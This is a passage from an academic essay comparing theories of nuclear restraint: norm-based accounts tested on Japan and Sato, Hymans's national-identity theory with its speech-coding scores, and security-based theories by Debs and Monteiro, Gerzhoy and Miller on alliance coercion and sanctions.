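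In May 1995, shortly after the NPT's members agreed to make the treaty permanent, three officials wrote a more candid document for the Japan Defense Agency, the defence ministry's predecessor, titled *Concerning the Problem of the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Rublee, who had not seen the text, believed that it contained a plan for a weapons programme. The full text, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Japan and America's Nuclear Posture* later made public, is about whether nuclear weapons would help Japan at all. The officials concluded that a Japanese bomb would wreck the nonproliferation regime, look like distrust of the United States and alarm the rest of Asia. They also concluded that Japan would lose any nuclear exchange because it is small and its cities are crowded.

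The officials then imagined the worst case, in which both the American alliance and the NPT had collapsed and other states were arming. Even then they doubted that nuclear weapons would help "a trading nation that depends on the stability of the international society". This counts against the view that only the American guarantee keeps Japan non-nuclear. But their reasons were trade and geography, so the passage supports Solingen at least as well as it supports Rublee.

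### What Sato wanted

Eisaku Sato, Japan's prime minister from 1964 to 1972, announced in December 1967 that Japan would not make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. These three non-nuclear principles helped him win the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974. In private he had been much less averse to nuclear weapons. On 13 January 1965 he told the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that he expected the United States to retaliate at once with nuclear weapons if China went to war with Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (2008). He suggested the weapons could be launched from the sea.

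Sato's advisers held similar views. Two of them, Teiji Yabe and Kiichi Saeki, met him in March 1967 to discuss nuclear policy. The report they appear to have given him advised against a Japanese bomb, but recommended preparing for the possible introduction of American nuclear weapons and addressing the public's aversion to them. Nine months later Sato promised to keep American nuclear weapons out. He seems to have gone against the advice to conform to public opinion, rather than because he had come to oppose nuclear weapons himself, although Kishi cautions that nobody can prove what the meeting led to.

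In a declassified document at the National Security Archive, American officials noted reports that Sato had asked how long Japan would need to build a bomb. They also thought he sincerely favoured nonproliferation, provided the rules did not discriminate. He may have disliked the spread of nuclear weapons and still wanted to know his options.

### Why Japan ratified the treaty, and what has held since

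Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. Rublee's own account of the delay fits conformity and identification better than persuasion. Assurances about the three principles satisfied the left, while security guarantees and a settlement of nuclear energy questions satisfied the right. Officials and politicians in the centre mostly supported ratification because refusal would have damaged relations with the United States. Defence specialists later told her that the nuclear debate was never as intense again, because Japan had made a commitment and was unlikely to break it.

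Rublee nevertheless ranks persuasion as the strongest influence on Japan, though she also gives weight to identification with the United States and to the need to be consistent after signing the NPT. As *Social psychology can be used to understand nuclear restraint* (2008) summarises her argument, Japanese policymakers support the treaty because it promotes a norm they believe in, even though they doubt that it will stop every other state. Her interviews provide some support for this. A senior defence official who had trained in the West told her that he felt uneasy discussing nuclear strategy without moral judgements, and said of nuclear weapons, "More instinctively, I hate them."

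It is hard to describe Sato and his advisers as socialised into not wanting nuclear weapons. A more convincing reading is that they accepted restraint because of the US alliance and public opinion, and that a later generation of officials grew up taking it for granted. Hughes (2008) also gives reason for caution, arguing that Japanese leaders have made sure that constitutional and other legal rules do not seriously prevent them from building a nuclear deterrent. He does not claim that they have deliberately pursued a hedging strategy.

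Japan offers a modest test of whether fear of speaking out was the main thing holding back demand for a bomb. In 1999 a junior defence minister had to resign after saying that Japan should debate having nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, the foreign minister and the ruling party's policy chief both called for such a debate and kept their posts. If fear had been the main restraint, demand should then have become more visible. But a *Yomiuri Shimbun* poll the next month found that 80 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the three non-nuclear principles and 18 per cent wanted to revise them.

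The prohibition on hosting foreign weapons looks less secure. In 2022 the former prime minister Shinzo Abe suggested studying a NATO-style arrangement for sharing American nuclear weapons. The discussion soon faded, mainly because the public showed little interest, according to the Stimson Center's *Japan’s Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance*, but it has since returned. Albessard (2026) finds that Japan still deliberately rejects a bomb of its own, while the public debate has widened to nuclear sharing, nuclear-powered submarines and whether to allow American nuclear weapons into the country. That pattern is consistent with identification, as is Rublee's finding that most of the few Japanese advocates of a bomb in the 2000s made American approval a condition.

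### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

Sato's request to McNamara also shows why scholars need to distinguish the norm against using nuclear weapons from the norm against acquiring them. Sato was willing to see them used on Japan's behalf but did not build any. Nina Tannenwald developed the idea of the nuclear taboo, the norm against use, to explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. She argued that a growing moral stigma made their use unacceptable. Realists reply that leaders were simply being prudent, and other scholars describe a tradition of non-use that rests on reputation.

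Even conclusive evidence for a taboo on using nuclear weapons would not establish a norm against acquiring them. The taboo restrains states that already have the weapons, whereas renunciation is a choice by states that do not. A government can think using the bomb would be monstrous and still want one to deter an attack. The taboo might even encourage some states to acquire nuclear weapons, because although it makes the weapons less worth having, it also makes an ally's promise to use them on a state's behalf less believable.

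Survey experiments suggest that the American public may not feel bound by the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Schwartz (2024) also challenges the common assumption among policymakers that a state's allies would strongly disapprove if it used them. He argues that people favour their own group and often see violence as a moral way to protect their relationships. If he is right, a state would face the least disapproval from its allies, whose opinion it probably values most.

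### Is there a taboo on having them?

William Walker stated the objection in the title of his article, *The absence of a taboo on the possession of nuclear weapons* (2010). The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear arsenals indefinitely, and a practice that the most powerful governments openly follow is not taboo. Walker reads Article VI as half of a bargain, in which those five commit to abolition in return for every other state's permanent renunciation. A state may therefore keep its side of the bargain because it expects something in return, without thinking that the weapons are wrong.

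Norm scholars can accept most of this, because a norm can apply to one category of state and not another. They point to Ukraine in the early 1990s. Ukrainian officials wanted recognition as the owners of the Soviet weapons on their territory, but the NPT had only two categories, nuclear-weapon state and non-nuclear-weapon state. Ukraine could not get other governments to accept a third, and staying outside the treaty would have made it an anomaly. On this account, the treaty's unequal categories narrowed Ukraine's choices even though they let five states keep their arsenals.

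Campaigners have since tried to create the taboo that Walker found missing. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, bans possession for every state that joins, but the nuclear-armed states have stayed out. *The Great Unraveling*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, describes the disarmament norm as deeply contested and warns that governments are making nuclear weapons respectable again in their security policies. Walker's objection therefore still holds for possession, but it is weaker against the claim that a norm discourages states without nuclear weapons from starting a programme. *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility* (Walker, 2020) examines how nuclear weapons become embedded in a state and hard to remove, which is a reason to expect norms to work better before a programme succeeds than after.

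### The response to the 1998 tests

When India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, the UN Security Council condemned them and the United States imposed sanctions. The United States had lifted most of the sanctions by the end of 2001, and in 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let India buy uranium although India had not joined the NPT. If the social penalty for testing was this small and brief, it is hard to see why it would have deterred other states from testing.

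Norm scholars reply first that neither country had broken a promise, because neither had joined the treaty. India had spent decades denouncing it as discriminatory, and they treat its refusal as contestation, meaning an open challenge to a rule, rather than secret cheating. According to research published in 2018, the Bush administration won India its exemption by arguing that proliferation was mainly a problem when irresponsible governments did it, and that practical security mattered more than strict compliance with the rule. American officials evidently thought they needed a justification, and offering one worked better than dismissing the norm would have.

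This shows that governments took the norm seriously enough to argue about it, but not that it constrained them. It also reveals a large exception. A government that expects to be useful to Washington can hope to be treated like India rather than Iran, and many of the states most capable of building a bomb are American allies. Gibbons accepts that the NPT's influence has depended on cooperation between the nuclear powers, above all the United States and the Soviet Union, and expects less cooperation in future. If that is right, some of the influence attributed to the norm came from the powers that sponsored it.

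### Uneven acceptance across regions

The norm has spread unevenly. Latin America and Africa are nuclear-weapon-free zones, but Iraq, Libya and Iran faced accusations of violating their NPT commitments, and South Asia has two nuclear-armed rivals. Many non-aligned states that belong to the treaty have resisted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors much wider access. Critics suspect some of these states want to keep open the option of building weapons. Others argue that the "universal" norm mainly reflects Western priorities, since it puts nonproliferation ahead of disarmament and access to civil technology.

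Norm scholars have a fairly good answer to the first suspicion. Studies of the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear policy review found that American steps towards disarmament made non-nuclear states more willing to accept tougher nonproliferation measures. A government protecting a secret weapons option would have no reason to respond this way. Scholars writing since 2015 have also argued that open dispute can strengthen a norm by making it more legitimate, and that governments interpret international rules through local experience.

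That does not explain why secret programmes were concentrated in the Middle East, where regional threats and Solingen's inward-looking coalitions are both better explanations. Also, if obedience, protest and open violation are all compatible with a healthy norm, no behaviour could count as evidence against the argument. Rublee's prediction is easier to test. She expects restraint to weaken if the treaty's institutions decay, because campaigners would lose the promises they quote and officials would lose their audience. In Japan, restraint should weaken even if the American guarantee remained just as strong.

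## The argument that national identity decides who wants the bomb

Norm scholars think many governments had to learn not to want nuclear weapons. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans instead asks why any leader wants them at all.

### Fear, pride and four types of leader

The book's second chapter, *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, sets out his answer, which depends on a leader's "national identity conception". This is the leader's sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally ranks against others. The main comparison may be with one country, a bloc or foreigners in general. Unlike a judgement about the current balance of power, this conception can persist despite evidence that the nation is doing badly. Charles de Gaulle, for example, wrote that France could not be France without greatness, and blamed any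 mediocrity on the faults of Frenchmen.

Hymans sorts these conceptions along two dimensions. The first is solidarity, or whether the nation and its rival have anything in common. An "oppositional" leader sees only a clash of interests and values, whereas a "sportsmanlike" leader competes with the rival but thinks that both belong to some larger community. The second dimension is status. A "nationalist", as Hymans uses the word, believes that the nation is naturally the rival's equal or superior, while a "subaltern" believes that it will never be the rival's equal. Combining the two dimensions gives four types, each with its own likely nuclear policy.

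| Type of leader | Feelings towards the rival | Wants the bomb? | Other nuclear policies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Probably | Develops independent technology and resists the nonproliferation regime, but may accept a superpower's guarantee for the time being |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear without pride | Probably not | Seeks a superpower's guarantee, keeps asking for a firmer one, and goes along with the regime |
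| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride without fear | Probably not | Develops independent technology, resists the regime and turns down guarantees |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Probably not | Supports the regime and makes little effort to get a guarantee |

Hymans thinks a decision to build the bomb takes both fear and pride, and only the oppositional nationalist feels both when dealing with the rival. Fear makes a leader overestimate the threat, miss nuances and want to act quickly. It also makes the leader want to feel less afraid, and a powerful weapon can help with that even if it makes the country no safer. A frightened leader without pride looks for a protector, but one who is also proud believes that the nation can build a deterrent and handle it without accidents, and would rather stand alone than accept help.

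Hymans calls the arrival of such a leader "practically a sufficient condition" for a decision to build, as long as the state has some nuclear experience and fairly intense contact with the rival, and the leader has a fair degree of control over the government.

### Why restraint is the normal case

Nobody can reliably predict whether a first, small arsenal will deter an enemy, make no difference or provoke an attack. Hymans concludes that a leader needs unusual certainty to go ahead, and that fear and pride together produce it. A leader who fears a rival but doubts the nation's abilities will worry about accidents and losing allies, while a confident leader who does not fear the rival sees no reason to provoke it. Both would hold back even without a norm against nuclear weapons.

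Rublee expects restraint to weaken if the NPT's institutions decay, whereas Hymans's theory implies that most leaders would still not want the bomb. His theory also implies that a sportsmanlike nationalist may build advanced nuclear plants for prestige, and reject the NPT because it divides the world into haves and have-nots, without intending to make a bomb.

Norms may still matter at an earlier stage. Hymans does not try to explain where leaders' conceptions come from, except to note that most choose among those already current in their society. He also accepts that a proud leader may expect abstention to bring more status than a bomb would, which makes sense only if other governments admire abstention.

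### France, Australia, Argentina and India

Hymans tested the theory on two countries that built the bomb and two that did not. By his estimates, France had the latent capability from 1950 and decided to build in 1954, while India had it from 1958 and decided to build in 1998. Australia and Argentina both had it from 1961 and never decided to build. He argues that all four faced a stronger regional power and had a well-placed nuclear bureaucracy, so neither condition can explain the difference. For Australia, he has to count China as the stronger regional power, which is a generous reading because he elsewhere calls Australia's geographical position supremely "lucky".

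In France in the early 1950s, the nationalists who wanted the bomb and the pro-European politicians who opposed it feared Germany about equally, according to Hymans's later essay *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2021). They differed in their confidence that France could stand up to Germany alone.

Australia shows the same contrast between two prime ministers. *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans 2000) describes Robert Menzies, who governed from 1949 to 1966, as deeply afraid of Asian communism and convinced that Australia could not resist it alone. In 1950 Menzies agreed to host British nuclear tests without consulting his cabinet or asking for anything in return, because he hoped to tie Britain to Australia's defence. John Gorton shared the fear but had more faith in Australia. In 1957 he told the Senate that the country should not rely solely on a deterrent held by Britain and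 the United States. He became prime minister in 1968 and pushed for an Australian bomb. The effort collapsed after 1972, when the country came under leaders who were proud of its independence but did not fear its Asian neighbours.

Walsh (1997) disagrees with Hymans about Menzies. He dates Australia's attempt to procure nuclear weapons to 1956–63, when Menzies was prime minister, and Broderick (2017) quotes his view that Australia wanted them under "purely national" control. In June 1961 the cabinet authorised Menzies to support a British test-ban proposal on condition that Britain recognised an obligation to provide Australia with a nuclear capability "if ever necessary". Hymans reads this as a request for a firmer guarantee, to be used only in a major war, and notes that Menzies did not then seek an agreement on how the transfer would work. His reading is defensible, but a guarantee of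 this kind is hard to distinguish from an attempt to get nuclear weapons. If Menzies wanted Australia to have its own weapons in a crisis, then fear without pride can bring a leader close to seeking the bomb.

An account from the Lowy Institute attributes the later push to Gorton's nationalism and to outside events: China's 1964 test, Britain's withdrawal from Asia and the American defeat in Vietnam. These events probably helped Gorton's case, but he had already argued for an Australian deterrent in 1957, before any of them. This supports Hymans's view that leaders bring their beliefs into office.

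Hymans expected to confirm that Argentina's military government of 1976–83 had sought nuclear weapons. A senior nuclear official then showed him a box of secret papers from the official's basement, including minutes of high-level meetings, budget plans and plant blueprints. Hymans concluded that Argentina had never pursued the bomb. Its refusal to join the NPT and its costly nuclear programme match what he expects of sportsmanlike nationalists. If he is right, Argentina is also weaker evidence for Solingen's argument than it looks, because Menem gave up an expensive and suspicious programme that nobody in power had meant to turn into a weapon.

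India is harder to interpret. Jawaharlal Nehru's conception of the nation dominated among India's leaders into the 1990s, until the Hindu nationalist Atal Bihari Vajpayee took office in 1998. Vajpayee decided to test within days, when the panel his government had formed to study the question had hardly begun work. Hymans treats this haste as a sign of emotion rather than calculation. But Vajpayee's party had campaigned on building nuclear weapons, so he may have been carrying out an earlier plan. Hymans concedes that 1998 is a debatable date for the decision. India tested a device in 1974 and later built up a stock of bomb components under leaders who, according to the theory, should not have wanted an arsenal.

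Some of the four countries test the theory better than others. Hymans began with the hypothesis that fear and hatred of an enemy were enough to make a leader want the bomb. In Australia he found that every prime minister from Menzies to William McMahon feared Asian communism, yet only Gorton pushed hard for a bomb. On the flight from Sydney to New Delhi, he added pride as a second dimension and reclassified the prime ministers. The revised theory fits Australia because he designed it to. Argentina, the last country he visited, is better evidence because the documents there contradicted what he had expected to find.

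### When the leader does not control the outcome

Gorton is also a problem for the theory. He was an oppositional nationalist who led a capable state for three years, yet Hymans records no Australian decision to build the bomb. The obvious explanation is that Gorton lacked enough control over the government, but Hymans says this condition is not very restrictive, because top leaders tend to control nuclear institutions even in otherwise decentralised states.

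Japan poses the same problem over a much longer period. Its prime ministers have held very different views of the country and its neighbours, and it has remained non-nuclear under all of them. One reply is that leaders can differ in many ways without any of them combining fear and pride. Sato, for example, feared China, but in 1965 he asked McNamara for American retaliation, which is how an oppositional subaltern should behave according to the theory.

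In 2011 Hymans turned to institutions in an article on Japan, *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*. Veto players are people or bodies who must consent before a policy can change, and the article's subtitle refers to "domestic institutional barriers" to a Japanese bomb. Such barriers plausibly explain why Japan's policy has not changed, but they limit the original theory, because even an oppositional nationalist might change little in a state with many veto players.

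Libya poses the opposite problem, because its policy changed while Gaddafi stayed in power. Hymans cites an American intelligence commission that thought a likely cause was the programme's failure to make progress in three decades. On that view, Gaddafi may still have wanted the bomb but given up hope of getting it.

### Coding speeches, and a later test on North Korea

In the book, Hymans measures the conceptions of the four countries' leaders by counting references in their speeches. He had come to value counting as a student in Paris, when he tallied statements about the United States in French history textbooks and didn't find the anti-American bias he had been sure was there. He later used the same method in *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* (2008), which gives the formulas.

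The first step is to find the rival, which is the outside country or group that appears in the most paragraphs. The score for opposition is then

K / (K + W)

where K is the number of paragraphs that mention the rival and W is the number that mention a wider community containing both nations, such as "the world". A speech with 30 paragraphs of the first kind and 10 of the second scores 0.75. The score for nationalism is

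A / (A + B)

where A is the number of paragraphs that mention the rival alone, and B is the number that mention the rival together with a wider community to which the speaker's nation belongs. Hymans's reasoning is that a leader with high national self-esteem compares the nation with the rival directly, while a less confident one brings in a larger group as a screen. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

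By this method's count, North Korea's New Year statements from 1975 to 2008 contain 2,182 references to outsiders, of which the largest group, 683, are to foreigners in general. Kim Il Sung scored 0.74 for opposition and 0.78 for nationalism in 1975–79, and Kim Jong Il scored 0.88 and 0.89 in 2006–08. The lowest opposition score, 0.54, came in 1985–89, when the nuclear programme began to make dangerous progress. Hymans can answer that the desire for a bomb was constant and only the pace varied, but then the scores are little help in predicting when a programme will speed up.

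A more basic objection is that leaders may be posturing, since a dictator has good reason to denounce foreigners in a New Year speech whatever he privately believes. Hymans replies that records from North Korea's allies match the speeches. In 1962 North Korea's foreign minister asked the Soviet ambassador who could impose a test ban on countries that were perhaps already working successfully towards nuclear weapons. In 1976 North Korean diplomats falsely told Hungarian colleagues that their country already had warheads.

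These records are good evidence that North Korea wanted the bomb long before the end of the Cold War left it isolated. They are weaker evidence that identity was the reason, since the country had real enemies and had survived nearly three years of American bombing, which could also explain why it wanted the bomb. Hymans also had no comparable private records for Kim Jong Il, whose New Year statements appeared as unsigned editorials, and he admits that this part of his case is "less than solid".

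NSI (2017) later reported that expressions of pride and strength in speeches by Indian and Pakistani leaders and by Kim Jong Un signalled an intention to test nuclear devices. But a leader who has already ordered a test may use proud language to prepare the public for it, so the finding does not show that pride caused the original decision to build the weapons.

In 2008, Hymans doubted that North Korea would disarm while Kim Jong Il was in power, and it did not. He also suggested that the country might never field an arsenal, because rulers who run the state as a family business manage scientific projects badly. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, so he was wrong about its ability to build them, although he was right about its intentions.

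### Identity as a public argument

Leah and Lyon (2010) argue in *Three visions of the bomb* that Menzies's, Gorton's and the disarmers' visions of Australia's nuclear identity have competed for decades, and that none has finally won. They object to Hymans's earlier picture of one identity replacing another in neat phases. Australia has belonged to a nuclear-free zone while hosting facilities central to the command of American nuclear forces.

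Hymans responds by measuring individual leaders instead of the nation. He had planned to use school textbooks to measure a national identity that top politicians shared, but dropped the idea when he found how much leaders of the same country disagreed. Measuring leaders answers the objection, but it leaves out the contest that decides which kind of leader takes office.

Other scholars, such as Ursula Jasper in her work on Swiss neutrality, study that contest directly and treat identity as a public argument about what the nation is. Such an identity can restrain a leader who does not share it, because opponents can object that a bomb would betray what the country stands for. It should also outlast a change of leader, so it would explain long periods of unchanged policy better than Hymans's account does.

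Long and Grillot (2000), in *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies*, take a middle position. They study identity as political elites openly express it, and focus on a sense of belonging rather than enmity. Their cases are South Africa and Ukraine. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts these among only four countries that have given up nuclear weapons on their territory.

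White South African leaders saw their country as part of the West and spent decades seeking a Western promise to defend it. NATO turned them down, and Britain ended a naval agreement with them in 1975. In April 1978 Prime Minister John Vorster approved a three-phase strategy to get Western attention with nuclear weapons. South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If its territory came under threat, it would consider secretly telling the United States or other powers about them. If those powers still did not help, it would consider announcing the weapons or testing one. Long and Grillot call this strategy blackmail. By 1989 the fading Soviet threat had removed what leverage the weapons gave, and they had become an obstacle to rejoining the West.

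The same identity therefore supported first building the weapons and then destroying them. The leaders' judgement of how the West would respond had changed, so identity explains their goal better than their nuclear policy. Long and Grillot also reject Solingen's explanation, because South African businesses were silent on the nuclear question and opposition parties did not challenge the government over it. Yet their account of the reversal relies on sanctions, the departure of more than 100 companies between 1985 and 1988, and de Klerk's wish to end the country's economic isolation. Solingen's theory can accommodate all of these, even if no exporter lobbied against the bomb.

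Ukraine's leaders described their new country as "100% European". President Leonid Kravchuk said its membership of the community of European nations depended on giving up its nuclear weapons. Ukraine wanted Western money and recognition at the time, so he too may have been posturing. In November 1993 parliament attached thirteen conditions to its ratification of the START I arms-reduction treaty. It removed them only after Russia and the United States agreed in January 1994 to compensation, help with dismantlement and security assurances. A European identity helps explain why Ukraine wanted a settlement with the West, but parliament still held out for better terms.

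## The rival view: security needs and great-power pressure are enough

Solingen, Rublee and Hymans all argue against an older theory in which threats explain nearly all of a state's decision to seek nuclear weapons. Bradley Thayer stated it most boldly in 1995, when he called security the only necessary and sufficient cause of proliferation. On that view, far more than nine states should have the bomb, because many others have faced serious threats.

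Scholars who still put security first accept that this prediction failed. They think the older theory considered what a state would gain from a bomb but ignored how its rivals and allies would react. Given those reactions, a threatened state may hold back because a bomb would make it less safe, or because a stronger state stops it. Coalitions, norms and identity add little if these two reasons explain most cases.

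### Provoking neighbours and allies

A government that builds a bomb to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who may arm in response. It may also lose an ally that opposes the weapon. T. V. Paul argues in *Power versus Prudence* (2000) that prudent governments take these reactions into account.

Paul's argument concerns states other than the great powers, and it starts with the level of conflict in their region. Where conflict is low or moderate, an attack is unlikely, so a bomb would add little protection and might create an enemy. A state in a long and bitter rivalry with a neighbour is already in danger, and its government may decide that a bomb is worth the reaction it would provoke. Paul adds that restraint depends on how closely a state's security is tied to that of others, including its adversaries. He compares pairs of similar states: Germany and Japan, Canada and Australia, Sweden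 and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil. Canada fits his argument easily because it had no regional enemy to deter.

Other cases are harder for Paul's theory to explain. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, point out that the Soviet Union and Pakistan built the bomb although each could expect an arms race. Sweden and Iraq had no firm security guarantee and were in dangerous regions, yet neither acquired the bomb. Paul's prediction for Sweden also depends on whether a scholar classifies Cold War Europe as a zone of high conflict or a stable one. The region was full of troops and nuclear weapons, but the two blocs never fought there.

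### Wanting the bomb and being able to get it

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add a more drastic reaction, which is a military attack on the nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. In their theory a state needs both willingness and opportunity. It is willing if it expects the bomb to improve its security by more than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if attacking the programme would cost its enemies more than living with the bomb. In symbols, a state gets the bomb only if

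B > C and W > L

where B is the security benefit of the bomb, C is the cost of the programme, W is the cost to an enemy of a preventive war, and L is what the enemy loses if the state succeeds. When W is smaller than L, the threat of attack is credible even if nobody voices it. The state must then give up or risk a strike.

A serious threat raises a state's benefit from a bomb (B). Conventional military strength lowers that benefit but also makes the state harder to attack (higher W). Weak states therefore have the most to gain from nuclear weapons but are the least likely to get them.

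An ally's protection reduces a state's need for a bomb, but it also makes it riskier for an enemy to attack the state's nuclear programme. A state no longer wants the weapon if its ally reliably protects all of its security interests. If the ally protects only some of them, or might leave, its protection can instead shelter the state while it builds a bomb.

| Security position | Wants the bomb? | Can get it? | Example in *Nuclear Politics* |
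|---|---|---|---|
| No serious threat | No | Does not matter | Brazil |
| Serious threat, no protector, strong against its enemies | Yes | Yes | Soviet Union |
| Serious threat, no protector, weak against its enemies | Yes | No | Iraq |
| Serious threat, reliable protector | No | Does not matter | Japan |
| Serious threat, unreliable protector | Yes | Yes, unless the protector can force it to stop | Pakistan (built the bomb), Taiwan (did not) |

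Debs and Monteiro conclude from the record that no state has built the bomb without perceiving a serious threat, and that no weak state has built one without a great-power protector. Brazil wanted prestige and had mastered the necessary technology by the 1980s, but it had no one to deter. Its navy minister from 1979 to 1984, Maximiano da Fonseca, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

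The theory also answers Sagan's puzzle about why France built a bomb when other threatened European states did not. West Germany's nuclear ambitions alarmed Moscow so much that Washington feared being dragged into a war and forced Bonn to stop. Sweden lost interest as tensions in Europe eased and it realised that the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked. France wanted more freedom from the United States to pursue its own broader goals, and neither superpower objected strongly enough to stop it.

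This is a better answer than the older security theory allows, but its explanation of France relies on a desire for independence from Washington rather than on danger. Belgium and the Netherlands could also have wanted more independence. Explaining why French leaders wanted it so much more probably requires something like Hymans's account of national pride.

### How much is left for coalitions, norms and identity

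Debs and Monteiro accept that leaders' economic interests, beliefs and psychology can affect what they want. But they argue that the security environment shapes all three and explains more of the pattern.

Their strongest objection to Solingen is that some inward-looking regimes built the bomb and others did not. They list the Soviet Union, China, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea in the first group, and Egypt, Iraq and Libya in the second. The type of coalition cannot explain the difference, but military strength and protection might. Solingen never claimed to explain the Soviet and Chinese bombs, but the objection still holds for South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

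Rublee's critics note that six of today's nine nuclear states had the bomb before the NPT took effect, so the treaty's norm cannot explain why those six armed and others did not. They also think the superpowers promoted the treaty largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and that much of what Rublee calls persuasion could be coercion.

Andrew Coe argues in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) that if Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have done the same. Neither side would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over their allies, so they worked together to stop everyone. This is a plausible origin for the norm, but it does not settle what effect the norm had later. The Japanese officials who grew up taking restraint for granted may have believed in the rule regardless of why the superpowers made it.

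Debs and Monteiro are more tentative in their case against Hymans. They "wager" that studying a state's enemies will explain more than studying its leader, because the leader's fear must have something to do with the state's real enemies. That is probably right for many countries, but it works less well for Australia in the 1950s, when Menzies and Gorton looked at the same region and drew different conclusions.

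### When the protector makes threats

Gene Gerzhoy counts twelve of twenty-seven American clients that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. This suggests that a security guarantee doesn't always remove an ally's desire for a bomb. He argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon its ally.

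An ally in a dangerous position cannot know whether its patron will still be willing to fight for it in ten or twenty years, so it wants both the patron's protection and a bomb of its own. The patron responds by threatening to withdraw its protection if the nuclear work continues. It must also promise to keep protecting the ally if the work stops, because otherwise the ally gains nothing by complying. The threat succeeds if the ally depends heavily on the patron's forces.

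Gerzhoy tests this on West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The country had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons on its soil that its own forces could physically access. It still sought a bomb, and gave up under a combination of American threats and assurances.

In a review of the article, *Article Review 50* (Miller 2016), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that Debs and Monteiro's theory cannot explain Bonn's interest in a bomb, because the United States fully shared West Germany's one serious enemy. Debs and Monteiro could reply that German leaders doubted the American promise to protect them. But if even this guarantee was unreliable, it is hard to see which would count as reliable, and the theory becomes much less able to predict which allies will want a bomb.

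Miller also asks how much reassurance is enough. After the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO allies to share control of some nuclear weapons, West Germany again began to consider acquiring its own. American troops alone were evidently not enough to reassure it.

Debs and Monteiro agree that the United States coerced West Germany, but they expect threats of abandonment to work only on allies that are weak compared with their enemies. A strong ally could finish the bomb alone, so the patron has to offer it more protection. Taiwan was too weak against China to risk losing American support, even after that support began to shrink in the 1970s. For South Korea, they emphasise renewed American guarantees, whereas Miller emphasises the threat of sanctions. The United States used both, and the case does not show clearly which mattered more.

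### Why successful sanctions are hard to see

Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes already under way. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), found that sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases. Matthew Fuhrmann notes in the roundtable that the failures include South Africa in 1975–82, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that these figures miss most of the effect. He combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions has worked mainly by deterring states from starting a programme.

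The threat of sanctions became credible once Congress began writing penalties into law in 1976. Governments that depend on American trade, aid or troops have a lot to lose, so the threat deters them from starting a weapons program. Those that start one anyway either depend little on the United States or want the bomb enough to accept the penalties, so sanctions fall on the states least likely to give in.

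Suppose twenty governments are tempted to build nuclear weapons, and sixteen of them depend on the United States. Those sixteen never start because they fear sanctions. The other four start and carry on despite being sanctioned. A list of imposed sanctions would show only four failures, even though the threat of sanctions had prevented sixteen programmes.

The historical pattern fits this. Nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States.

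Sanctions can still stop an existing programme if the government underestimated the risk of them. Taiwan and South Korea began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s and did not expect punishment. On Miller's account, Iraq and Iran backed down, Iran at least for a time, when international sanctions proved much broader than they had expected.

The main difficulty is separating the effect of the NPT from that of the exporters' joint controls on nuclear technology, because both date from almost the same years. Miller finds the same relationship between dependence and restraint after 1976 whether or not his model includes NPT membership. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may have changed the rules even for states that did not join, and that a change in 1970 is hard to separate statistically from one in 1976.

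Miller's emphasis on dependence is a partial answer, since a treaty open to everyone does not obviously explain why states dependent on the United States in particular held back. But he also thinks dependent states are more sensitive to norms the United States promotes, and dependence on trade overlaps with Solingen's outward-looking coalitions. His finding is therefore good evidence that American policy mattered, but much weaker evidence that fear of punishment was enough without the other influences.

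### States without guarantees, and states that resisted pressure

Critics of the security view point to Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, all of which renounced nuclear weapons without an American guarantee. They also point to Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which built the bomb despite American opposition.

Defenders of the security view reply that a guarantee is only one possible reason for restraint in the first group. Argentina and Brazil faced no serious threat. Debs and Monteiro trace South Africa's bomb to the rise of pro-Soviet governments in Angola and Mozambique after 1974, and to the loss of American support once Jimmy Carter took office in 1977. By their logic, South Africa had less reason to keep its weapons once the regional danger eased in the late 1980s. Their account explains the timing of the bomb reasonably well, although Sagan pointed out that the research had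 begun earlier.

Egypt is harder for the security view to explain, because it had a nuclear-armed enemy on its border and should have wanted a bomb. Under Debs and Monteiro's theory, the main reason for its restraint has to be a lack of opportunity, since Israel could have attacked an Egyptian weapons programme. That may explain why Egypt has no bomb, but not why it ratified the NPT. A government that fears an attack today could stay outside the treaty, keep its specialists together and wait for a better moment. The theory therefore explains which states acquire nuclear weapons better than it explains which states formally give up the option.

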